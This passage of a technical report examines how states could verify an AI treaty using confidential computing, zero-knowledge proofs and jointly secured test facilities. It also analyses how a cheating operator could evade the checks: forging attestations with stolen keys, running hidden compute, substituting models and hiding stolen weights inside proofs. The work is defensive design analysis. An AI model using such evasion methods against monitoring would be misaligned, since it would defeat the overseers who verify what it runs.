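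Google Cloud offers developers a similar arrangement, in which an app checks the server's attestation and then sends the server encrypted requests that no other machine can read. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference that treats the model's owner as a separate party. The design does not show that Anthropic runs its own models this way.

The closest parallel to an international inspection is a developer placing secret weights on a customer's premises. The customer has the machines and might want to copy the weights, much as a rival state would if it hosted the tests. NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use its technology for such deployments.

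Interest in confidential computing extends well beyond AI companies. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 technology managers in which 18 per cent said their organisations already used it in production and another 57 per cent were testing it. Gloria Z hopes that an agreement could build on this demand. An app on a user's phone already checks a server's attestation before sending anything, and an inspector could check the same servers in the same way. Companies that sell private AI services would then pay for much of the development.

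### How many chips it covers, and what it costs

A leading model needs many AI chips working together, so protecting only a single chip would be of little use. By April 2026, NVIDIA had released a confidential computing mode that protects eight H100 chips and the switches between them as one unit, though it does not encrypt the links between chips. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links too. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that eight-chip systems work with the encryption switched on. Ansari (2026) wrote that April in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several AI chips, but this claim came from an earlier report and was already out of date.

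NVIDIA says its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors as a single unit. The company describes the system as in full production and lists 288 gigabytes of memory for each AI chip. Four of these chips could hold the one-terabyte model from the running case, which is too large for the combined 640 gigabytes of eight H100s.

Large training runs need more than one rack. If the Prover's 200,000 chips were all in Rubin racks, there would be nearly 2,800 racks. Each rack could serve its own copies of the model independently, but training would constantly send data between racks. At a conference in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA presented the company's approach to protecting several machines at once. One open problem they listed was how to tie separate components together so that nobody can pass off one device's report as another's.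 NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one common way of deploying protected software, lists the H100, H200 and B200 but not yet Rubin.

The protection slows recent hardware only slightly. NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion parameters on its Blackwell Ultra chips with the protection on and off, using fourteen combinations of request length and number of simultaneous requests. The protection reduced throughput by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent, and only two of the combinations reached the 98 per cent of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. Long requests lost less throughput than short ones at most levels of traffic, because each encrypted instruction to the chip starts a larger piece of work when requests are long.

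These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and they cover inference, not training. At a site with 200,000 chips, the measured losses would be equivalent to removing 2,000 to 15,000 of them. A large developer would notice the higher figure, but it alone would not be a reason to refuse an agreement.

### A prototype for testing secret models

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system for testing a model when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. The developer wants to hide the weights and the auditor the test. Both check the attestation of a newly started TEE, encrypt their files for it and upload them. The TEE hashes the files, runs the test in a sandbox and deletes everything when it shuts down. It publishes only the overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

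The system can then serve the same model to users. Before accepting a request, a second TEE checks that the weights' hash matches the published one. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model and the model's test score. A user who receives a dangerous answer could show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the test. In the running case, the Verifier wants this link between the tested model and the deployed one.

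The prototype used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter. It ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to AI chips. The researchers sent 500 prompts for each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compared the results with those from an ordinary processor and from a single AI chip running the uncompressed model.

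| Set-up | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, unprotected | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the protected processor cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as an AI chip. The first figure fits the prices in the table, but the second is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the AI chip. The protected processor cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip, mostly because it is a processor rather than an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected AI chips to reduce the overhead to about five times, and NVIDIA's later measurements suggest that it could be far smaller.

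The prototype shows that the steps work together, but on a model less than a hundredth the size of the one in the running case. In one step, a TEE compresses the model and certifies that the small version came from the large one. A developer could then have the small version tested and deploy the large one. That would be risky under an agreement, because the two may behave differently and the certificate only shows that one came from the other. The Prover should have to submit the version it will deploy.

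### Why a treaty is harder

Confidential computing was designed for customers who don't fully trust the company that owns the data centre. That company has a reputation to protect and little to gain by taking its own servers apart. In the running case, the Prover owns the machines, employs the guards and may want to cheat. It also has years to study the chips and access to a state's laboratories.

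In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of leading confidential computing products. Intel and AMD replied that these products were not designed to resist such attacks. NVIDIA takes a similar position. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" among the threats that its chips should stop, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". This exclusion is reasonable for most cloud customers, because cameras and locked cages keep strangers away from the machines, but it does not help a Verifier who is concerned about the people with keys to the cages. The 2025 results have also weakened Schnabl and colleagues' assumption that memory encryption would stop physical attackers.

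A Prover already has its own weights, but it might break into one of its chips to extract the signing key and sign false attestations. The chip could then run an untested model while the Verifier received reports that it was running the declared one. If the Verifier had a complete list of the chips, each stolen key would let the Prover lie about only one of them. To hide what 10,000 chips were running, the Prover would have to repeat the attack on many servers, unless it could substitute one machine's report for another's, a problem that Nertney and Gilson raise.

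Attackers have also defeated TEEs without touching the hardware, for example by running a program on the same machine and inferring secrets from tiny differences in timing. Makers have patched many of the flaws that allow such attacks. Gloria Z regards these flaws as numerous but fixable, and notes that some come from features that make processors fast, so fixing them would slow the processors down. An agreement would need a rule for what happens when somebody finds a new flaw. Until the Prover updated its machines, the Verifier could not rely on their attestations, and taking 200,000 chips out of service for an update would be expensive.

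The chip makers are a deeper problem. A Verifier accepts an attestation because the maker has certified the chip's key. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can issue such certificates could produce valid reports about any software, without a chip. The maker, a government that compelled it, or a spy who stole its master key could do this.

Whichever country's chips the Prover uses, either the United States or China has a reason to object. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American companies, so if the United States were the Prover, China would have to believe that none of them would help their government deceive it. If China were the Prover and used American chips, the United States would have good reason to believe the attestations, but China would worry that the chips contained a hidden way to leak its models. With Chinese chips, the United States would have to trust a rival's companies.

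Most of the design is secret, so neither state can settle the matter by examining it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, notes that the company has published some components but that most are sealed inside the chip or available only as compiled programs. NVIDIA's patents provide more detail, but in broad legal language that is hard to interpret.

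Commercial demand may not close these gaps, because a company selling private AI services has to convince ordinary customers and their auditors, and gains little from also being able to withstand a hostile state. Gloria Z expects an attacker to start with routine neglect, such as updates that nobody installed or a signature check left empty.

### Work that no attestation covers

An accurate attestation also omits everything at a site outside the one protected environment it describes, including any second environment the operator might start with a different model. Gloria Z considers this the main gap between commercial confidential computing and verifying an agreement.

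Gloria Z gives the example of a site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, so leaving 1 per cent of the work unreported hides 10¹⁷ operations per second. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues sets a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations for training a model. The hidden work would reach that total in 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days (she rounds it to 100). Newer chips and larger sites shorten the time considerably.

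| Chips at the site | Operations per second per chip | Time for a hidden 1% to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10¹⁵ | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ (Rubin, 16-bit numbers) | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ (Rubin, 8-bit numbers) | 7 days |
| 200,000 | 10¹⁵ | 6 days |

These times assume that the chips always run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, 116 days would become 289. The times also depend on the threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and reaching that threshold would take ten times as long.

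Limits on training are hard to check by adding up chip-hours, because the threshold stays the same however large the site is. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 32 chips running all year would reach 10²⁴ operations. At a site with 200,000 chips, that is 0.016 per cent of the total, far too little to detect this way. The rule in the running case is easier to check because it concerns wide deployment. A hidden 1 per cent of 10,000 chips is 100 chips, enough for about seven copies of the model if they are H100s.

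Requiring every chip to attest would narrow the gap. For the deployments covered by *Supported Platforms*, NVIDIA requires the operator to assign all the AI chips in a server to one protected virtual machine, which leaves none for another virtual machine. The Prover could still attest, shut down the protected program and run something else until the next challenge. The Verifier could detect this if the program created a new secret key each time it started, kept it only in protected memory and used it to answer challenges. The key would disappear at shutdown, so the restarted program could not answer the next challenge with it.

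The Verifier would then have to account for chips that never attest, including any that the Prover reports as broken or idle or fails to declare. This means counting and guarding hardware, and inspectors are better equipped for that than for judging software.

Attestation also doesn't show how much computation a chip has done. A Prover could exaggerate the work done on some chips to hide work done on others. AI chips have built-in counters that record their activity, and a Verifier could compare those with the declared work. But the counters can reveal something about the data, so NVIDIA disables them when full protection is on. A Verifier that wants both privacy and a precise account of the computation would need a new kind of counter that reports only coarse totals.

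Gloria Z suggests several other checks. The Verifier could require a chip, without warning, to run a quick calculation that uses the declared weights. A chip holding another model would have to load those weights first and would finish too late. Power meters and network taps could show whether the declared work matches the electricity used and the data sent. None of these checks is conclusive alone, but a Prover would have to keep its false accounts consistent with all of them. Nobody has yet shown how small a share of hidden work the checks could detect together.

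### Making the hardware easier to trust

Engineers could start by publishing the designs of the most important parts. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the small security component that holds a chip's keys and measures its software. Some Chromebook laptops already contain such a component. Experts from both states could examine an open design before either state relied on it. They would still need to know that the factory had followed the design, and Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing remains hard to check.

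If an attestation required keys from several hardware makers, no single company could forge it. Apple already does this for the most sensitive parts of its system, but its suppliers are all American. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would need to trust at least one of the makers. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same test on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which result to believe. But they note that every additional machine receives a copy of the Prover's weights, and a flaw in any one machine could leak the model.

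Each chip could also derive its key from tiny physical variations that arise during manufacture, using a physically unclonable function. The maker would then not have to generate or store the key. Someone would still have to record at the factory which public key belonged to which chip, and inspectors from both states could do that together.

Guards and cameras from both sides would address the physical attacks more directly. If the Prover's engineers could not open a server without the Verifier knowing, they would have little chance to extract a key. Ansari argues that an agreement should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, because no hardware can keep out a determined state indefinitely. But the Prover would have to accept foreign monitoring inside its most valuable buildings, which would bring back some of the exposure that confidential computing was meant to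 avoid.

The most ambitious proposal, which Petrie and colleagues call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds new hardware around the AI chip. As Ansari describes it, a second processor sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The second processor could have an open design even though the AI chip does not.

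Because this processor monitors everything the chip does, it could close the completeness gap for that chip. It could count all the operations, record hashes of the training data and show that the chip had not done certain kinds of work. It could also enforce rules, for example by letting the chip run only with a licence that several governments had approved and had to renew periodically. Many states would probably refuse to depend on chips that other governments could switch off, so an agreement might include the monitoring but not the licence.

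No working FlexHEG exists. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Engineers also don't know how much passing all of the chip's data through a second processor would slow it down. Having one processor enforce everything also gives attackers a single target.

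Ansari lists both FlexHEG and treaty-grade TEEs among the methods that still need research. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in 2027, the hardware would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035. States that wanted an agreement sooner would have to put guards around the chips they already have, or choose a design in which neither side needs to trust the other's hardware.

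## Zero-knowledge proofs: showing that a rule was followed without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the running example, the statement might be that the model with a particular commitment gave a certain answer to a certain request. The Prover would send a file measured in megabytes, and the Verifier could check it without having the weights or running the model. Neither state has to trust the other's hardware, because the Prover makes the proof and the Verifier checks it, each on its own machines.

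Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest Prover can produce a proof the Verifier will accept. Soundness means that a dishonest Prover has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted with any feasible amount of computing. Zero knowledge means that the Verifier learns nothing about the secret data except that the statement is true. Checking the proof should also be much quicker than rerunning the computation, since otherwise the Verifier would need a large data centre of its own.

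### Turning a multiplication into one equation

A language model mostly multiplies tables of numbers (matrices). Suppose a tiny model has a secret table of weights with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is a public table with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), where the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. A trillion-parameter model may multiply about a trillion pairs of numbers for every token, far too many for the Verifier to check one by one.

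Random numbers let the Verifier check them all together. After the Prover has committed to the weights and the product, the Verifier picks random multipliers, say 1 and 10 for the columns of the product and 1 and 3 for its rows. The first row gives 19 + 10 × 22 = 239, the second gives 43 + 10 × 50 = 543, and together they give 239 + 3 × 543 = 1,868. If the product is right, the four secret weights a, b, c and d must satisfy a single equation:

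65a + 87b + 195c + 261d = 1,868

The Verifier can work out the multipliers on the left from the public input (65 is 5 + 10 × 6, for example). The true weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 satisfy the equation. If the Prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the right-hand side would have been 1,898 and the equation would have failed. A Prover could make a wrong product pass only by guessing the multipliers in advance, and real systems draw them from a range too large for this to be feasible. The Verifier does not need to be present, because the Prover can derive the multipliers from a hash of everything it has committed to.

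The Verifier still cannot calculate the left-hand side, because it doesn't know the weights. The Prover therefore uses a commitment that lets it prove the value of a weighted sum of the committed numbers. The proof then works backwards through the model, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about that layer's weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output. This continues until only the user's original request is left to check.

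This procedure is sound but not yet zero-knowledge. Each proof gives the Verifier one equation about four unknown weights, so after four proofs with different multipliers it could solve for all of them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates that a proof system without protection against such leaks would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Zero-knowledge systems mix committed random numbers into the sums, so the values the Verifier sees look random but the check still works.

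Some steps in a model, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, are not multiplications. For these, the two sides publish a table of inputs and outputs, and the Prover proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

Rounding is more troublesome because a proof needs exact arithmetic, while a re-execution check can allow for small differences. Solberg therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. The Prover has to serve this version to its users, although it behaves slightly differently from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, the converted version picked the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Two newer models lost at most 1.7 points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics after conversion.

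### What has to be public

The Verifier has to know which equations to check, so most systems make the model's architecture public, including the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. This would reveal an algorithmic secret if the developer's design is unpublished. Cankaya points to newer proofs for image-recognition networks that also hide the architecture and reveal only the model's approximate size. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose something similar for language models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The Prover would commit to a private description of the architecture, and a general-purpose checking program would read it within the zero-knowledge proof. They have not built this system.

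Most systems also let the Verifier see the request and the answer, which would be unacceptable for users' conversations or military work. The Prover could instead keep both secret and prove that they match the hashes recorded at the site's boundary. The Verifier would then learn only that the committed model produced some hidden answer to some hidden request. Proving the hashes takes little extra work. Solberg measured the core of this work at 2.8 millionths of a second per 64 bytes for the hash function BLAKE3. At that rate, it would add about a thousandth of a second for a conversation of 20,000 characters.

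### How fast the proofs have become

Early systems could handle only small models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one of them, ZKML, took about an hour to prove a single run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, later cut the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. zkLLM reached 13 billion parameters in 2024, and two systems from November 2026 went considerably further.

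| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses 17 billion |
| Chip time per proof | 803 seconds | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Hardware | One AI chip | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Proof size | 0.18 MB (7-billion version) | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
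| Time to check | 2.4 seconds (7-billion version) | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

FlashProve comes from Anthropic and several academic and industrial partners. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Prover first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which is enough for roughly 16 million requests. Making a proof then takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. Both overheads are far below the factor of 1,000 or more that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight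 Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical of such proofs.

FlashProve is fast partly because its model is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the proof has to cover only that part. FlashProve also proves less than Sable. Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most likely next one according to the model. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Chatbots usually pick among several likely tokens at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. Sable checks every token, the random choices and where the reply stops, but its proofs are unsuitable for secret weights.

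A treaty would need both features in one system. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which aims to prove complete replies in zero knowledge, reports that one test on 134 million table entries took 12.5 seconds and produced a 1.4-megabyte proof. The start-up Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for language models, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labelled its measurements alpha results. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer, so many machines can work at once. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation, which matters more for an audit.

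A bug in the Verifier's program might let a false proof pass, and one in the Prover's program might cause the proofs to leak weights. Anthropic and its partners proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. But Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and no formal check covers the program that makes the proofs. A state would want its own experts to examine that program before running it on secret weights.

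### What 100 chips can check in a day

Even at an overhead of 72 times normal operation, proving every answer would take far more chips than producing the answers. The Verifier can instead request proofs for a random sample of the recorded requests. Cankaya calculates what this would achieve with zkLLM at a site of 200,000 chips. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip makes about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the site, make about 10,800. By the sampling formula, if more than 0.028 per cent of the records were false, the chance of at least one failed proof in a day would be above 95 per cent.

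In the running case, 0.028 per cent of the work equals the output of 56 chips, enough for about four copies of the terabyte model. That would be a very good result, but the 803 seconds are for a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of model size, so each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, which is slightly larger than the one in the running case. If proving time grew in proportion to size, each proof would take 100 times as long, and a chip would finish about one a day.

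| Model and assumed growth in cost | Proofs per day from 100 chips | False share that a clean day rules out | Equivalent chips at the site | Chips needed to rule out 0.028% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 10,800 | Above 0.028% | 56 | 100 |
| 100 times larger, square root | 1,080 | Above 0.28% | 560 | 1,000 |
| 100 times larger, proportional | 108 | Above 2.7% | 5,500 | 10,000 |

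With proportional growth, about 5,500 chips could run an untested model without spoiling a clean day, which would be a serious violation. The Prover could restore the original precision by setting aside 10,000 chips, or 5 per cent of the site, but a developer would object to losing so many. The Verifier could also wait for more results. Thirty clean days with 100 chips would rule out an average false share above 0.09 per cent, though a short burst of cheating could still go undetected.

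The square-root assumption comes from zkLLM's own measurements on models of different sizes, but other measurements are mixed. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, which fits slow growth. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the time needed by a system called DeepProve grew nearly in proportion to model size, from 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 to 526 seconds for the large one, which has about six times as many parameters. Proportional growth is the safer assumption for a very large model, because part of the work, such as the commitment to the weights, has to grow in proportion to their number and probably takes up a larger share of the total as models grow.

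FlashProve makes the choice of assumption much less important. At about 9 seconds per proof, 100 chips would make over 900,000 proofs a day. If the trillion-parameter model used all its parameters for every token, it would have about 60 times as many active parameters as Llama 4 Maverick. If proving time grew in proportion, 100 chips could make about 15,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.02 per cent. If the model used as small a fraction of its parameters as Maverick does, the bound would fall below 0.001 per cent, which is less than the output of two chips.

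These figures assume that every check of a false record fails, but two models often choose the same next token. Suppose the Prover served a close substitute that agreed with the declared model 86 per cent of the time, as Solberg's converted model did with its original. A check of one token would then catch about 14 per cent of the false records, and the bound would rise from 0.02 to about 0.14 per cent, or 280 chips. That bound is still useful, and checking more tokens per record would lower it. But the model would have to compute in exact whole numbers, and nobody has yet demonstrated a proof at this size.

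The proofs could also be used to smuggle out secrets. If each proof stayed at 18.8 megabytes, 15,000 a day would send 282 gigabytes out of the site. Zero-knowledge proofs contain many random-looking numbers, so a thief who had tampered with the Prover's software could hide stolen weights among them and remove a terabyte in about four days. The Prover could prevent this by having a second, separately written program check each proof on site and release only the result, but the Verifier would then have to trust that program. Smaller proofs would reduce the problem for both sides.

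### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that a committed model came from a declared method and committed data. It is much harder to produce than a proof of inference because every training step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight affected the error, and changes the weights. A large training run may repeat this millions of times.

The largest model for which researchers have proved any training has 13 billion parameters, and they proved only a single step of fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the proof took a system called VeriLoRA about 250 seconds on one A100 chip. VeriLoRA covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proofs of training that changes the whole network have involved much smaller models. zkDL handled image-recognition models with tens of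 millions of parameters, and Liang and colleagues note that another system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step on the image-recognition model VGG-11.

Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, proving a 10,000-chip run in the time the run took would require five billion chips, about 250 times the number of frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this figure for existing methods but argue that a different design could avoid most of the extra computation.

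In one design, the trainer first publishes hashes of the architecture, the data and the starting weights. During training, the chips hash some of the intermediate results in every layer, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The Verifier then picks a training step. The trainer repeats that step on ordinary chips and feeds the results into a program whose correct execution is proved in zero knowledge. This program checks that the results match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the multiplications is correct. The proof takes a lot of computation, but it covers only a small part of the work, and it uses the same rounded arithmetic as the chips.

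Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model with a $100 million budget. Most of this would pay for making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. The added cost would also be higher when developers split individual layers across chips, because the existing way to make that traffic repeatable reduces bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

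They think a working demonstration could take about three years and would require solving thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. Leading developers rely heavily on mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, so the first version would apply to few of the models an agreement is most likely to cover.

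For some rules, states may not need a proof of training and could instead prove a property of the finished model, as Liang and colleagues do. The Verifier chooses a scoring method and a range of acceptable scores, and the Prover commits to the weights. The Verifier chooses the test questions only after this commitment, so the Prover cannot adjust the model to them. The Prover then runs the test and proves the score. The 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model cover only the main operations on a text of 512 tokens, but the computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took.

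Such a proof fits the rule in the running case, which requires a deployed model to have passed its tests. But the Prover has to see the test questions to make the proof, so the Verifier would need new ones for each model. If the questions concerned weapons, a rival might also learn from them what the Verifier knows.

Rules on the amount or method of training still need checks on training itself. A ban on all training would be simpler to verify, because the Verifier could check that the chips only run permitted models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on inference-only checks alone, because checks on training are technically harder but would allow states to continue some of it.

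### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers one computation and does not show which model answered other requests. To show that the committed model is in use everywhere, the Prover has to connect the proofs to a complete record of the site's traffic, and the Verifier has to rule out hidden cables and undeclared sites. Without an independent record, the Prover could run the committed model separately, produce valid proofs of its answers, and serve users a different model.

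The Prover also chooses when and where to make the proof. A correct proof shows that the model gives a certain answer to a certain request, but not that a particular chip calculated it at a particular time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include network taps because a trainer could otherwise commit to a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place. A proof system therefore replaces the machine that would re-run the sampled work, but not the equipment that records the work.

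A proof is also only as good as the rule it concerns. If a test fails to detect a dangerous ability, a dangerous model can pass it, and the Prover can produce a valid proof that it passed. Rules that call for judgment are especially difficult because someone has to turn them into an exact calculation. For example, the Prover could prove that an agreed program found no weapons research in its users' conversations, but users who knew how the program worked could phrase their questions to avoid detection.

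### Cheaper statistical proofs

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the computation needed for a proof by checking only a few steps of each model run. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which combines the values of units in the previous layer. The Prover runs the model and commits to all these values. The Verifier picks a random unit in the last layer, asks for its value and the values that fed into it, and checks the calculation. It then picks one of those earlier units at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

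Checking a path works better than checking scattered units. When Anchuri and colleagues compared models that behaved differently, the differences appeared mostly in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually have missed them. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the user's actual request. In tests on an image-recognition model and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the method detected every substantially different model. The Prover needed milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same Llama model.

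The method gains this speed by accepting weaker security. Experiments support its ability to detect a substituted model, but it doesn't prove that every step was right. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate values and none succeeded, but a state with years to prepare might find a better one. The method is also not zero-knowledge, because the Prover reveals some of the model's weights and internal values in every check. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to make it zero-knowledge. Until somebody does, the Verifier could use the method directly on open-weight models, but on secret models only inside a protected machine.

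### Computing on data that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read. Multi-party computation splits each number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The number 7, for example, might be split into 12 for one party and −5 for another. Each party calculates with its own pieces, and the parties combine only the final results.

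Both methods could run the Verifier's secret questions on the Prover's secret model without showing either side the other's data, which a zero-knowledge proof made by the Prover cannot do. But they are much slower than normal computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add significant overhead, and that in multi-party computation much of it comes from messages between the parties. Researchers have applied both methods to language models, but testing a trillion-parameter model would be far more demanding. Neither method by itself shows that the Prover supplied the weights it really uses, so the two sides would still need a commitment to the weights and a way to check it against the deployed model.

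### Secrets that have to last for decades

All these methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had independently found flaws in some of the methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software update cannot remove them without changing the method. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had expected to switch to newer, "post-quantum" methods in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

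The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies' statement names no algorithm and leaves open whether the flaws affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which proof systems are at risk. The older zkLLM uses elliptic curves for its commitments, while FlashProve and Sable use hash functions. The companies say the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST are unaffected. One of them is built from hash functions, which is mildly reassuring for the newer systems. But the standards cover encryption and signatures, not zero-knowledge proofs, so a state that used a proof system based on elliptic curves would have to replace it separately.

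A weakness can harm the two sides at different times. Soundness only has to last until the Verifier has checked the proof, because a forgery method discovered in 2040 does not make a genuine proof from 2030 false. The Verifier is in danger if the Prover already knows about a weakness and keeps it secret. The companies say that the weaknesses they found have always existed, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A state could therefore have found the same weaknesses earlier without disclosing them.

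The Prover is at risk for much longer, because the Verifier can store everything it receives and attack it again when better methods appear. This matters most for secrets that stay sensitive longest, such as users' medical questions and some military records. Encrypted copies of such data are a particular risk, because a rival could record them as they travel between buildings and read them all if the encryption fails in, say, 2045.

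The choice of commitment can reduce this risk. Some commitments are equally consistent with every possible content, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal what the Prover committed to. No commitment can both hide its content this completely and be impossible to open falsely, so the designers have to choose which property may depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. For long-lived secrets, it makes sense to hide the content unconditionally and let the protection against false opening depend on the problem, because that protection matters only until the check is over. The rest of the proof would also need to hide the secrets unconditionally. Encryption with a reusable key cannot do this, so the Prover should not send its longest-lived secrets over any line that a rival could record.

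## Jointly secured facilities for testing secret models

Nobody has yet made a zero-knowledge proof for a trillion-parameter model, so for now somebody has to run such a model to check it. A jointly secured facility is a computing site that both sides have inspected and continue to guard. They can test secret data there and let only agreed results leave. In the running example, the Prover would bring the weights and the sampled records, and the Verifier would bring its tests. Both governments would learn whether the model had passed and whether the records were genuine, and the facility would then erase everything.

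### Where to put it

Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre in a country not closely aligned with either side. The host country or an international body would run it. The Prover and the Verifier would both check the hardware and watch the building, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The Prover would have to send a copy of its weights abroad. To avoid using a network connection that a rival could record, it could send the weights on encrypted drives and the keys by a separate route.

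Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" in which the Verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, because it has to trust their results. The Prover controls the room around them. It watches the screens, checks that staff take no storage devices out, blocks radio signals with metal shielding and limits how much information leaves. Baker and colleagues place this cluster away from the data centre being checked. Cankaya (2026) puts a similar room inside the Prover's site, so the weights never leave, and suggests that three server racks might be enough.

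A third party could also run the tests in a TEE on its own machines. *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that settles disputes about a model's answers this way. The company running the model publishes an encrypted log of each request and answer. If somebody disputes an answer, outside checkers rerun the request in TEEs. Several organisations each hold a piece of the decryption key, and they release the pieces only to TEEs with the right attestation. This arrangement needs the least new construction, but TEEs are weak against people who can open the machines.

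| | Neutral data centre | Trusted cluster on the Prover's site | Third party's TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Prover moves | Encrypted weights and records, to another country | Nothing beyond its own fence | Encrypted weights and records, to the third party |
| What the Prover relies on | The host country and the joint guards | Its own control of the room | The chip maker and the third party |
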